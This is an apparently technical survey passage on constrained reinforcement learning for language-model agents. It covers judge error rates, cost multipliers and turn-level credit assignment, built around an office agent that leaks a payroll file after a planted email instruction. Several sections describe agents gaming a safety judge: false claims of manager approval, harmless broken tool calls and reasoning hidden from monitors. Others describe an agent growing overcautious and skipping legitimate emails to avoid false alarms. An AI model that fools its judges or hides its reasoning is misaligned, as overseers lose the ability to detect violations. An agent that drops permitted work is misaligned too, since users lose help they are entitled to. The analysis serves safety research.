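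Longer transcripts seem to make judges worse. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges had to choose the better of two transcripts. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. The office agent's 10,000 tokens fall between these lengths, but an agent that spends hours writing code could easily exceed 32,000. When *The Oversight Gap* (2026) increased the length from 2 to 64 turns, two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts fell to barely better than chance, and their results on short transcripts didn't predict the drop.

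More text can help a judge when transcripts are short. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested six models on identifying the hidden aim of conversations designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Accuracy rose steadily from conversations under 1,500 characters to those over 4,000. But 4,000 characters is only about 1,000 tokens, so this doesn't conflict with the drop at much greater lengths. A judge may have too little evidence in a very short conversation and overlook the evidence in a very long one. A developer would therefore need to test a judge on transcripts as long as the agent's own, and again if the agent's episodes become longer during training.

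### What judge errors do to the budget

Take a judge much better than those in the table, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If the office agent's true violation rate is 1%, the measured rate is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 3.87%.

The agent is exactly at its budget, but the violation rate used in the dual update is almost four times that budget. With the step size of 10 used earlier, λ rises by about 0.29. If the agent stopped committing violations altogether, the judge would still flag 3% of episodes and λ would rise by 0.2 at every update, so the agent can't meet a measured budget of 1% just by removing violations.

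The agent can meet the budget by avoiding whatever causes the false alarms. Suppose they all come from legitimate emails with attachments to people outside the company. Once λ is above 1, the agent does better by failing these tasks than by being flagged. It learns not to send those emails, and λ keeps rising until about two-thirds of the false alarms are gone. An observer would see the measured rate fall to 1% and might conclude that the constraint was working.

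If the developer knows the judge's error rates, the true violation rate can be recovered with

(measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In this example, the correction gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.01. The developer could instead leave the measured rate alone and set the budget at 3.87%. Either change fixes the average used in the dual update, but not the labels on individual episodes. About three-quarters of the flagged episodes are still clean, so the cost critic learns mostly from false alarms and the policy update discourages the behaviour that causes them.

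The correction also adds noise. With 512 episodes, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.98 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for perfect labels. With AgentDoG 1.5-4B's error rates on ATBench, the standard error would be about 4.7 points. The developer also has to know the false-positive rate precisely. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 29,000 clean episodes with reliable labels.

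The larger problem is that the judge's error rates depend on the agent's behavior, which training changes. Suppose the agent learns to send fewer attachments, and the false-positive rate falls from 3% to 2% while the agent's true violation rate doubles to 2%. The judge now flags 3.76% of episodes. If the developer still uses the old false-positive rate, the corrected estimate is 0.87%, so λ falls even though the agent is committing twice as many violations as the budget allows.

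To prevent this, the developer can keep checking the judge on episodes from the current policy. In the original example, the judge flags about 20 episodes in a batch of 512, of which about five contain violations. A person or a stronger model could review those 20 and remove most of the false alarms, which would correct the individual labels as well as the average. Finding the violations the judge missed is harder because only about one in 960 unflagged episodes contains a violation, so a reviewer would have to read hundreds of transcripts to find one.

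### AgentDoG as a training signal

The AgentDoG team also used their judge to train agents. This was ordinary reinforcement learning with a combined reward, not a constraint. The simulator's rules gave each episode a task score U and the judge gave it a safety score S. On ordinary tasks the reward was U, and on malicious requests it was S. On tasks where the environment contained malicious instructions, it was

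0.25US + 0.25S + 0.5U.

If both scores are 0 or 1, an agent that completes the task but follows the malicious instructions receives 0.5, while one that ignores them but fails the task receives 0.25. Doing both well earns the highest score, 1, but the formula puts more weight on finishing the task than on safety, and the weights stay fixed even if too many episodes are unsafe.

The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 15,222 tasks. After reinforcement learning alone, its score for carrying out harmful requests on the AgentHarm benchmark fell from 57.5% to 28.5%. On AgentSecurityBench, the success rate of attacks fell from 90.4% to 65.0%. Success on ordinary tasks rose from 77.2% to 80.5% on the AgentDojo benchmark but fell from 49.4% to 19.4% on AgentDyn. The agent's score on a general test of tool use fell from 76.0% to 67.8%.

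The team got lower harm scores by training the agent on 28,705 safe transcripts that the judge had approved, mixed with ordinary tool-use data, and then using reinforcement learning. The AgentHarm score fell to 18.0% and the tool-use score rose to 81.3%. Success on AgentDyn was still only 22.8%, less than half its original level, so the paper's claim that the method preserves general usefulness seems too strong. Reinforcement learning also raised the success rate of attacks on AgentSecurityBench from 23.8% to 46.8%. False alarms from the judge could have made the agent too cautious, but the experiment has no comparison that separates them from other causes.

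### A vision model in the dual update

Two studies from 2026 added a model's judgement to PPO-Lagrangian directly. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description, to compare images from simulated driving with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". In June, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, proposed the update

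λ ← max(0, λ + η₁(J_C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)),

where c̄ is the average danger score from CLIP, τ is a reference level, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. They also used CLIP to give the agent a bonus for scenes that looked safe. They claimed that the danger score rose several steps before a collision, so that λ could increase before the cost arrived. On one setting of a driving simulator, MetaDrive Medium, they reported that the share of episodes with a cost more than four times the budget fell from 41% to 26%.

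*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) withdrew the claim that CLIP's scores anticipate collisions. The researchers tested whether the scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before contact with a barrier on a simulated racetrack. On their measure, 0.5 means no predictive value and higher values mean a useful warning. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the scores were if anything lower before a collision. A weight built from the CLIP scores did better at recognising contact already in progress, at 0.78 to 0.82, although the researchers tuned and tested it on the same frames. CLIP might therefore be useful as a cost model, but not as a cost critic.

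This update would have lost even a perfect warning, because c̄ averages the scores over a whole round of training and discards their order. In the long run, the extra term only shifts the budget, and with the racetrack settings it shifted a budget of 25 by about 0.001. The term's size never exceeded 0.005, while the typical gap between cost and budget was 15.2. When the researchers recalculated λ without the term, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. The June study attributed a small improvement in average cost, from 40.7 to 40.2, to the term. The September study reports the same two numbers and finds no evidence in them that the term helped.

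The other results also changed. With CLIP, the rate of very costly episodes was now slightly higher on MetaDrive Medium, at 28.0% compared with 26.0%. It rose from 14.0% to 32.7% on Easy but fell from 31.6% to 19.4% on Hard. On the racetrack, none of the 1,000 test episodes completed the first stage of the route, and cost was lower mostly because the car moved less. One version with a training return of 31.8 earned only 0.06 from the task itself, so most of its apparent success came from CLIP's bonus.

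This is a reason to test a judge's early warnings before using them to train a language-model agent. A developer could check whether the judge's scores rise in the turns before a violation, compared with similar turns in clean episodes. If they do, the scores belong in the costs or critic inputs of individual turns, where their timing can affect the advantages, because averaging them in the dual update loses the information about which turn was dangerous.

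### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Training rewards the agent for whatever lowers the judge's score, and deceiving the judge may be easier than behaving well. The office agent might learn to write "my manager approved this" before forwarding a file. If the judge accepts this false statement, it assigns no cost even though the violation still occurred. A larger λ strengthens the incentive to deceive the judge. Once the deception works, the measured violation rate falls, which lowers λ.

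Correcting for the judge's known error rates gives little protection if the agent learns to hide violations from it. Suppose the true violation rate doubles to 2%, but the agent has learned to disguise half of the violations the judge used to catch, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%. The judge flags 3.84% of episodes, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated violation rate of 0.97%, just within the budget.

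In a cruder version of this, an agent could raise its safety score by producing broken tool calls, which are harmless because they have no effect. AgentDoG therefore excluded episodes with broken or incomplete tool calls from the training loss. In constrained training, the developer would also have to decide whether these episodes count towards the violation rate. Counting them as clean would lower that rate and reduce λ. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that when a task needed no tools, judges often penalised short, direct answers and preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, so an agent could improve its score by adding them.

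OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that as the company increased reinforcement learning, its agents found more complex exploits that were harder to detect. A judge that works at the start of training may therefore fail later. The developer can reduce the risk by checking the agent's claims against tool results and permission records, and by keeping a second judge that isn't used in training. If the training judge reports fewer violations and the second judge doesn't, the agent has probably learned to fool the training judge.

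### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before they act. A judge that reads the CoT might find that the agent wrote that it has no permission to email a file, even when the email itself looks normal. But if the judge's cost label is used in training, the agent can lower its cost by leaving that statement out and still sending the file.

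OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of the document's guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also recommends adjusting graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment.

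This suggests using two judges for the office agent. One would read only messages, tool calls and their results, and its labels would train the agent. The other would also read the reasoning and alert the developer to problems, without affecting the reward or cost of any episode. The second judge is worth protecting because, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, a model that states its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

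As a compromise, the developer could let the second judge's measured violation rate affect λ but not the cost labels. Every episode in a batch shares the same λ, so no episode would score better because its reasoning hid a violation. This should put much less pressure on the reasoning than a direct penalty. However, the developer would be using the second judge to measure violations against the budget, so it would no longer be an independent check.

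Keeping reasoning out of training has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a similar mistake at OpenAI, where some graders had access to the reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

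Hiding the reasoning from the judge may not fully protect it from training pressure either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalise only a model's output, for example for using the word "detector", and then check whether the word also becomes less common in its reasoning. As the title indicates, such penalties can affect the reasoning too. One likely cause is that the same weights produce the reasoning and the output. Another is that GRPO applies a single advantage to the whole episode, so a penalty for sending the file also makes the reasoning before it less likely, including any admission that the agent had no permission.

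## How is a violation traced back to the turn that caused it?

In an example 20-turn episode, the office agent leaks a file. On turn 6 it opens an email containing a planted instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. On turn 12 it decides to comply, and on turn 17 it sends the file. A monitor on the email tool records a cost of 1 on that turn and does not count later breaches. The cost critic's forecast is 0.01 before turn 6, 0.20 once the email is open, and 0.90 once the agent has decided to comply.

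With γ = 1, the surprise on each turn is the change in the forecast plus any cost recorded on that turn. Turn 6 gets 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19 and turn 12 gets 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. On turn 17, a cost of 1 is recorded and the forecast falls to 0 because no further cost can follow, so the surprise is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. These sum to 0.99, the recorded cost minus the original forecast, so the surprises divide the violation among the turns that made it more likely.

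The table shows the cost advantage of selected turns under GAE with three values of κ. The last column shows it under GRPO, assuming this is the only violation in a group of eight episodes.

| Turn | What the agent does | κ = 0 | κ = 0.95 | κ = 1 | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Checks a calendar | 0 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 2.6 |
| 6 | Opens the email | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 2.6 |
| 11 | Looks up a phone number | 0 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
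| 12 | Decides to comply | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| 17 | Sends the file | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.6 |
| 19 | Writes a closing note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

GRPO penalizes even turn 19, which came after the leak and can't have caused it. This error partly averages out over many groups, because calendar checks like this one also appear in clean episodes, where every turn gets a cost advantage of about −0.4. Their average advantage therefore ends up near zero. But a batch with five violations is too small a sample for the errors to average out.

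*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for one action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn episode than in a single-turn task. The figure is only a rough illustration, since the survey also notes that the noise follows no universal rule based on length.

GAE with a large κ also assigns cost to turns that didn't cause the violation. At κ = 0.95, looking up a phone number on turn 11 gets almost as large a cost advantage as the decision to comply on turn 12. When the agent refuses on turn 12 instead, the predicted cost falls and turn 11 gets a negative cost advantage. With an accurate critic, turn 11's positive and negative advantages cancel out over many episodes.

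Turn 17 gets a small number even though it is the actual violation, because the leak was already 90% likely by then and sending the file raised the expected cost by only 0.10. If the agent had refused, the turn would have received −0.90, so the gap between sending and refusing is still 1.

### The agent's choice and the environment's response

The 0.19 on turn 6 is a problem because opening an email is a normal part of the job. The forecast rose because of the email's contents, which the agent couldn't know in advance. From a single episode, a state-value critic can't separate the effect of opening the email from the effect of its contents, because it forecasts cost only before the agent acts and after the environment has responded.

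Write Q_C(s, a) for the expected cost once the agent has chosen action a but before the environment responds. With γ = 1, the surprise then splits into two parts:

δₜ = [Q_C(sₜ, aₜ) − V_C(sₜ)] + [cₜ + V_C(sₜ₊₁) − Q_C(sₜ, aₜ)].

The left bracket is the effect of the agent's choice, and the right bracket is the effect of chance in the response. Suppose the agent always opens its email on turn 6, and 4% of emails contain a planted instruction. The forecast is 0.20 after a planted email and about 0.002 after any other, which averages to 0.01. Because the agent always opens its email, the forecast before the turn is also 0.01, so the left bracket is zero. When the email is a planted one, the forecast rises by 0.19, and the whole rise falls in the right bracket.

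In a batch of 512 episodes, about 20 would discourage the agent from opening email by 0.19 each, and the other 492 would encourage it by about 0.008 each. These effects cancel out on average only if the model generalises between the emails. Otherwise, the agent may become reluctant to read some kinds of email.

Zhang distinguishes decision errors, in which the agent had enough information but chose badly, from information gaps, in which it lacked information it needed. Sensible steps to gather information, such as opening the email, are a separate category. Most methods in the survey don't make these distinctions.

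One remedy is for the critic to make an extra forecast after the agent has written its tool call but before the result arrives. The change in the forecast up to that point estimates the left bracket, and the training system can ignore the change after it. This removes the effect of luck in the result, but it relies on the critic being accurate because the estimate no longer uses what actually happened.

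In a simulator, the critic can also receive information hidden from the agent. Zhang's SWEET-RL trains a privileged critic of this kind for multi-turn agents. If the office agent nearly always opens its email, a cost critic given the planted email as input would forecast about 0.20 from the start. Opening the email would then barely change the forecast, while the decision on turn 12 would still get 0.70. The critic can safely use any hidden fact that was settled before the action. If it also received the rest of the transcript, its forecast would already reflect the action it is meant to help evaluate.

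### Tokens or turns as the unit of time

Many implementations treat each token as a step, which makes discounting much more severe. With γ = 0.99 per token, a cost 10,000 tokens away shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴⁴, which makes it too small to learn from. Applied per turn, the same γ keeps 83% of a cost on turn 20, as calculated earlier. Similarly, a GAE parameter κ of 0.95 keeps 38% of a surprise 19 turns later if applied per turn, but less than 1% after 100 tokens if applied per token.

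A low γ does more damage than a low κ. If γ is below 1, the critic learns to predict a discounted cost, so even a perfect critic will predict almost no cost early in the episode. A low κ only makes the advantage depend more on the critic's predictions. If the critic has learned to predict a cost from the planted email, turn 6 still receives its advantage of 0.19 at κ = 0.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, recommend fixing both parameters at 1 when each token is a step, because even slightly lower values made training diverge. They found that γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9 worked well when each turn is a step. With those values, turn 6 of the example would receive half the surprise from turn 12.

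The Turn-PPO paper treats everything up to the start of the agent's response as the state and the whole response as one action. The critic makes one forecast per turn, and every token in the response shares the resulting advantage. The paper argues that this gives the critic a more uniform problem, because in a token-based version most steps add one token to the transcript, but the step between two responses adds a whole block of text from the environment.

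Turn-PPO also applies PPO's limit on policy changes to the whole response, which makes the limit much easier to reach. If each of 300 tokens in turn 12 becomes 0.1% less likely, the whole response becomes 26% less likely. This exceeds the 20% limit in these experiments, so the turn would stop contributing to the gradient. Applying the limit this way makes training more stable but restricts how much the agent can learn from one of the few violations in a batch.

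### When the policy and the multiplier count cost differently

The dual update normally uses the undiscounted cost of the episode, because that is what the budget limits. If the cost advantages use γ below 1, the policy update uses a discounted cost instead.

Suppose a choice on turn 1 raises the chance of completing the task by 0.15 and the chance of a leak on turn 20 by 0.20. At λ = 1.2, the choice has a net value of 0.15 − 1.2 × 0.20 = −0.09, so it is a bad choice. If the developer discounts cost by 0.95 per turn but doesn't discount reward, the leak counts for only 38% as much on turn 1. The net value becomes +0.06, and training encourages the choice.

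The resulting leaks push the measured rate up, so λ rises until it reaches about 2 and the choice is no longer worth making. But the higher λ also applies to later turns. A choice on turn 20 that adds 0.15 to completion and 0.10 to risk was worth making at λ = 1.2 but isn't at λ = 2. The agent therefore makes up for its early carelessness by being too cautious on later turns.

Discounting reward at the same rate removes this distortion if the reward and cost both arrive at the end, because they shrink by the same factor. It doesn't help if the cost arrives earlier or later than the reward. The agent could also lower its discounted cost by postponing a leak from turn 10 to turn 20, without changing the violation rate.

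Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) analyse a system with this mismatch in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*. They train the policy on discounted costs predicted by a learned simulator, but update the multiplier using the undiscounted cost of real episodes. They point out that even with a perfect simulator, these two updates wouldn't be gradients of a single objective. They tested the system on StarCraft battles and simulated robots, not on language models.

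They show that, over K updates, the average measured cost can exceed the budget by at most

(λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK),

where λ₀ and λ_K are the multiplier's values at the start and end. If the office agent's λ rises from 1 to 3 over 100 updates with η = 10, the average violation rate in those batches can't have been above 1.2%. The bound comes from the dual update alone, so it holds whatever discount the policy uses. They also prove that if the multiplier settles at a fixed value, the policy at that point is within budget. However, they don't prove that training will settle, and they don't put a limit on the reward lost to the mismatch.

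Their paper also includes a case in which training never converges. An unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a real cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and real cost of 0, and the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both. The multiplier rises forever, but the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action because the multiplier times a predicted cost of 0 is still 0.

PPO-Lagrangian is less affected by this because its advantages include the recorded cost, but a poor critic can still attribute the violation to the wrong turn. If the label arrives at the end of a 20-turn episode and the critic always predicts 0.01, then with κ = 0 the violation is attributed entirely to turn 20. A larger λ would only penalize that final message more heavily.

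For an episode of 20 turns, the simplest solution is to set γ = 1 for cost and use κ to control the noise.

### What turn-level critics have achieved

Li and colleagues compared Turn-PPO with GRPO and token-level PPO by training small open models on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO training crashed in three of the five comparisons. Dropping the division by the standard deviation didn't prevent the crashes, and neither did dropping the penalty for drifting from the starting model or using more varied tasks. Both versions of PPO completed every run. Turn-PPO's average reward was higher than token-level PPO's by 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. On Sokoban, Turn-PPO scored 2.29 and token-level PPO scored 1.93 with a 3-billion-parameter model, and they scored 3.74 and 2.90 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper reports one number per method, so the small differences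 on WebShop could be due to chance.

Two of their practical findings matter for a cost critic. The critic needed a learning rate five to ten times the policy's. PPO also did best when each episode in a batch came from a different task, whereas GRPO needs several episodes per task. A cost critic could therefore learn from 512 different tasks in a batch of 512 episodes, while GRPO with eight episodes per task would cover only 64.

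Assigning one advantage to each turn doesn't identify which part of the turn mattered. On turn 12, the agent may write 200 tokens of routine planning before the sentence in which it decides to comply, and those tokens get the same advantage as the decision. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives all the tokens in a response the same advantage.

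*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines both levels. Its critic makes one forecast per turn and one per token. The turn's advantage sets the average for the response's tokens. The token advantages, with their own mean subtracted, then raise some tokens above that average and lower others. On turn 12, the average blame per token would stay the same, but more of the blame could fall on the decision itself.

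Subtracting the mean was essential. In a test on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method succeeded on 72.8% of tasks. Adding the two advantages without subtracting the mean gave 55.0%, which was worse than using the token advantages alone (67.4%) or the turn advantages alone (59.8%).

Chen and colleagues also kept only the first two of the language model's 28 layers in the critic. This cut the critic's computing time by 87% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and by 91% on WebShop. Success rates were higher with the smaller critic than with the full one. A cost critic may need more layers, though, because it might have to connect a manager's instruction on turn 2 with the recipient of an email on turn 17.

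### Comparing actions from the same state

Training can also assign blame to individual turns without a critic. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which runs several episodes of the same task, as GRPO does. It then finds states that more than one episode reached and compares what happened after each action taken there. The final advantage adds this comparison to GRPO's usual score for the whole episode.

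Suppose eight episodes start with the same planted email in the inbox. Five agents open it, and one of them complies and leaks the file, which has a cost of 1. The average cost among these five episodes is 0.2, so complying gets 0.8 and refusing gets −0.2. The average cost across all eight episodes is 0.125, so the five decisions to open the email get an average of only 0.075. GiGPO therefore assigns most of the blame to complying, although the agent that leaked the file still gets 0.875 for opening the email.

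With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GiGPO achieved a success rate of 86.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 90.2% and 77.6%. On WebShop, GiGPO improved success rates by about 11 percentage points with the smaller model and 9 with the larger one. Its extra calculation took about half a second per update, compared with 363 seconds for everything else.

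These environments suit the method because they are small and the agents often revisit the same places. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states appeared more than once within a group. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that matching states may be hard to find in complex environments, in which case GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Two office episodes may diverge as soon as the agents word a message differently. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes GiGPO as needing a rule for deciding whether two states mean the same thing. A loose rule produces more matches but adds noise by comparing episodes with different histories, such as one where the manager approved the transfer and one where nobody did.

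Matching states also can't create violations, so the 92% of groups without one still give no cost signal. On the earlier adversarial tasks, with their 5% violation rate, the share would be 66%. *GAGPO* (2026) passes credit back through the turns as GAE does, but calculates it from grouped episodes instead of a learned critic, so it would have the same problem with rare costs.

### Replaying from the middle of an episode

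A more direct approach is to return to an earlier point and run the agent again. VinePPO, an earlier method for mathematical reasoning, did this instead of using a learned critic. As Zhang explains, it generates several continuations from a partial solution and uses their average result as the forecast. In mathematics, the system only has to give the model the same text again. For the office agent, the system also has to restore the mailbox and files, so the method works only in a simulator or another environment that can save its state.

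To check turn 12, the training system could run eight continuations from just before it and eight from just after. On average, 20% of the first set and 90% of the second would leak the file. The difference of 70 percentage points would have a standard error of about 18 points, so it would be large enough to identify the turn. These 16 continuations would take about as much computing as seven full episodes. Running eight continuations from each of the 20 turns would take as much computing as 84 full episodes.

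Replaying also solves the problem with turn 6, because the restored mailbox already contains the planted email. If the agent nearly always opens its email, the risk is about 20% both before and after turn 6, so opening the email gets almost no blame. Zhang shows that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, provided everything after the action follows the same procedure.

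A developer could replay only the episodes that contain a violation. If a batch has five such episodes, checking every turn in them would take about 420 extra episodes, nearly doubling the computation for the batch. Zhang's survey describes AgentPRM, which instead trains a critic because replaying tool calls takes too many resources. AgentPRM reports being eight times more sample-efficient than a version based on replays.

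### Asking a judge which turn was responsible

A language model can also read the finished transcript and identify the turn that caused the violation. Zhang describes TARL, which uses a language model as a judge to score each turn, and reports a gain of more than 6% in the pass rate on τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that use tools. TARL also added mathematics problems to the training data, so the judge may not account for all the gain. Another approach uses programs to score the turns they can check and a judge to score the rest.

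The judge could divide the cost already recorded among the turns, for example by giving 0.8 to turn 12 and 0.2 to turn 17. The total would remain 1, as it does when a model learns step costs from episode labels, and the judge would only have to read flagged episodes. Adding the judge's scores as extra costs would change what the budget limits, as graded costs do.

The judge may still pick the wrong turn. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) scores each step after the episode ends, without training a critic. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome isn't enough to distinguish bad luck from a bad decision. A judge given the outcome might attribute the leak to turn 6 because everything afterward followed from it. In a simulator, the developer could test the judge's choice by returning to that turn, substituting a different action, and checking whether the leak still happens.

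### Choosing between a critic and no critic

The most recent comparison favours turn-level critics. Chen and colleagues trained all five methods in the table on Sokoban, with rewards given either only at the end or throughout, and on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. The table shows success rates.

| Method | Critic's forecasts | Sokoban, reward at end | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld |
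|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | None | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Token-level PPO | Per token | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| Turn-PPO | Per turn | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| VETTA | Per turn and per token | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

Token-level PPO has a critic but did worse than GiGPO on both versions of Sokoban, so having a critic wasn't enough. VETTA's lead over Turn-PPO is less certain than Turn-PPO's lead over the other methods. The Sokoban results average three evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't show how much results would vary across training runs.

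Feng and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about critics. In their experiments with the smaller model, PPO succeeded on only 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 86.1% for GiGPO. But according to Chen and colleagues, that version of PPO copied the final reward to every response and calculated advantages separately within each one. Its critic therefore could not pass credit from one turn to another, which is the main reason to use a critic in a long episode.

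All of these comparisons used task reward alone, and the trained agents often succeeded on half or more of their tasks. A cost critic with five violations per batch has much less to learn from, so a turn-level critic might not have the same advantage when it predicts cost.

But rare costs are also a reason to use a critic, because it carries over its training from earlier batches. After 20 batches it has been trained on about 100 violations, although the older ones came from a somewhat different policy. GRPO and GiGPO compare only the episodes in the current group. A critic can also detect risky behaviour in an episode with no violation. Suppose the agent decides to comply on turn 12, but the email tool fails on turn 17 and the file is never sent. The episode's cost is 0, so a group of such episodes gives GRPO no cost signal, but the critic's forecast still rises by 0.70 on turn 12.

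Whether that jump affects the policy depends on κ. When the tool fails, the forecast drops by 0.90. With κ = 0.95, most of that drop carries back to turn 12 and cancels its cost advantage almost exactly. With κ = 0.5, turn 12 keeps a cost advantage of 0.67. A developer could start with κ near 1, while the critic is still inaccurate, and lower it for the cost advantages once the forecasts have proved accurate on held-out episodes.

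### What the critic has to read

Long-running agents often can't keep the whole transcript in their context, so the system drops old turns or replaces them with a summary. VETTA's critic reads the task, the latest observation and whatever history remains in the model's context. This may be enough to predict whether an agent will solve a puzzle, but the cost of an action can depend on something that is no longer there.

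Say the manager writes on turn 2 that payroll files must not leave the company, and on turn 10 the agent summarises its work without mentioning this rule. A critic that reads both the full transcript and the summary can detect that the agent has lost the rule, so its forecast of a violation might rise from 0.02 to 0.30 on turn 10. Training then penalises the agent for the summary. A critic that reads only the summary has no record of the rule, so training instead penalises the later turn on which the agent sends the file.

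To forecast cost, the critic needs the facts that determine whether an action is a violation and the text that the agent will use to choose its next action. The full transcript isn't enough by itself, because a critic given the manager's rule but not the summary might forecast cost as if the rule were still in the agent's context. If only the first breach counts, the critic also needs a record of whether one has already happened.

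A critic that has less information than the agent can even rate the safer action as the riskier one. Suppose half of the office agent's files go to outside clients. The agent usually sends these as secure links, which leak 10% of the time, while attachments to clients leak 20% of the time. It sends colleagues attachments, which never leak. Because attachments almost never leak overall, a critic that can't see the recipient learns to predict more leaks after links. With a low κ, training would push the agent towards attachments, even for clients. With κ = 1, the recorded costs would correct this over many episodes, but slowly if the agent rarely sends attachments to clients.

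Zhang proves a more general version of this point. If the recorded text leaves out something that affects both the action and the outcome, the data may not even show whether the action helped or hurt. This problem doesn't arise when the agent's choice depends only on random sampling and text that the critic can also read. The critic should therefore read everything the agent reads, even if that makes its input much longer. Zhang cites one set of software-engineering tasks in which episodes averaged about 131,000 tokens.

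## Should the constraint and its multiplier apply to the episode or to each turn?

The office agent has one constraint, which covers the whole episode. With γ = 1, its Lagrangian is

E[Σₜ rₜ] − λ(E[Σₜ cₜ] − d) = E[Σₜ (rₜ − λcₜ)] + λd.

Because λ multiplies the whole sum, it has the same value on every turn. A developer could instead give each turn its own constraint, E[cₜ] ≤ dₜ. Each constraint then needs its own multiplier, and the Lagrangian becomes

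E[Σₜ (rₜ − λₜcₜ)] + Σₜ λₜdₜ.

With a separate multiplier λₜ for each turn, a violation on turn 3 can count for more or less than the same violation on turn 17. Each λₜ has its own dual update, which compares the average cost on turn t with that turn's limit, dₜ.

A single λ sets the same exchange rate between cost and reward on every turn, but it still penalises some turns more than others because it multiplies each turn's own cost advantage.

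A single multiplier for the whole episode lets the agent take risks where they earn the most reward. Suppose the episode budget d is an average of 0.01 violations, and only four of the 20 turns, those that send or share something, can cause a violation. Dividing the budget equally gives each turn 0.0005, so the agent can use at most 0.002 of it. Per-turn limits that add up to d guarantee the episode limit, but they can make the agent give up reward that the episode limit would allow.

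Per-turn multipliers also complicate the cost critic. If an action on turn 12 causes a violation on turn 17, that violation has to be weighted by λ₁₇, not λ₁₂. The critic would have to forecast each later turn's cost separately, or forecast a weighted total whose weights change at every dual update.

### How risk adds up over an episode

Violations accumulate over turns in the same way as a judge's false alarms. If every turn carries an independent 0.1% risk of a violation, the share of episodes with at least one is

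1 − 0.999²⁰ = 2.0% over 20 turns, and 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18% over 200 turns.

A developer who sets a per-turn limit on short tasks and then gives the agent tasks ten times as long therefore allows about nine times as many bad episodes. Holding the episode rate at 1% requires a per-turn risk of about 0.05% over 20 turns and 0.005% over 200. As with false alarms, the episode rate will be lower if violations cluster.

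An agent can exploit either kind of limit by changing the length of its episodes. Under an episode budget, long tasks are harder to finish within the limit, so the agent may learn to stop early. Under a limit on violations per turn, averaged over all turns, it can add harmless turns. For example, an agent with one violation in every 100 episodes of 20 turns has a per-turn rate of 0.05%. Adding 20 calendar checks to each episode would halve that rate without preventing any violations.

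An episode limit also lets one dangerous turn account for all the permitted violations. Suppose 2% of tasks involve exporting payroll data, and the agent sends the data to the wrong place half the time. If it makes no other mistakes, its violation rate is 1%, which meets a 1% episode limit. Dividing that limit evenly over 20 turns allows 0.05% per turn. If the export always came on turn 17, that turn's average risk would be 1%, well over its limit. But if the exports are spread evenly across the turns, each turn averages 0.05% and meets its limit. To rule out a step that fails half the time, the constraint has to depend on the agent's situation rather than the turn number.

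### Why a multiplier for each turn is hard to estimate

If each turn has its own multiplier, the same λ₁₇ applies whether the agent is sending a contract on turn 17 of one task or checking a calendar on turn 17 of another. It will probably be too high for one and too low for the other. The agent can also move its violations to turns with lower multipliers. If λ₁₇ is 2 and λ₁₈ is 0.5, an unauthorised action that completes the task becomes worth taking if the agent waits one turn.

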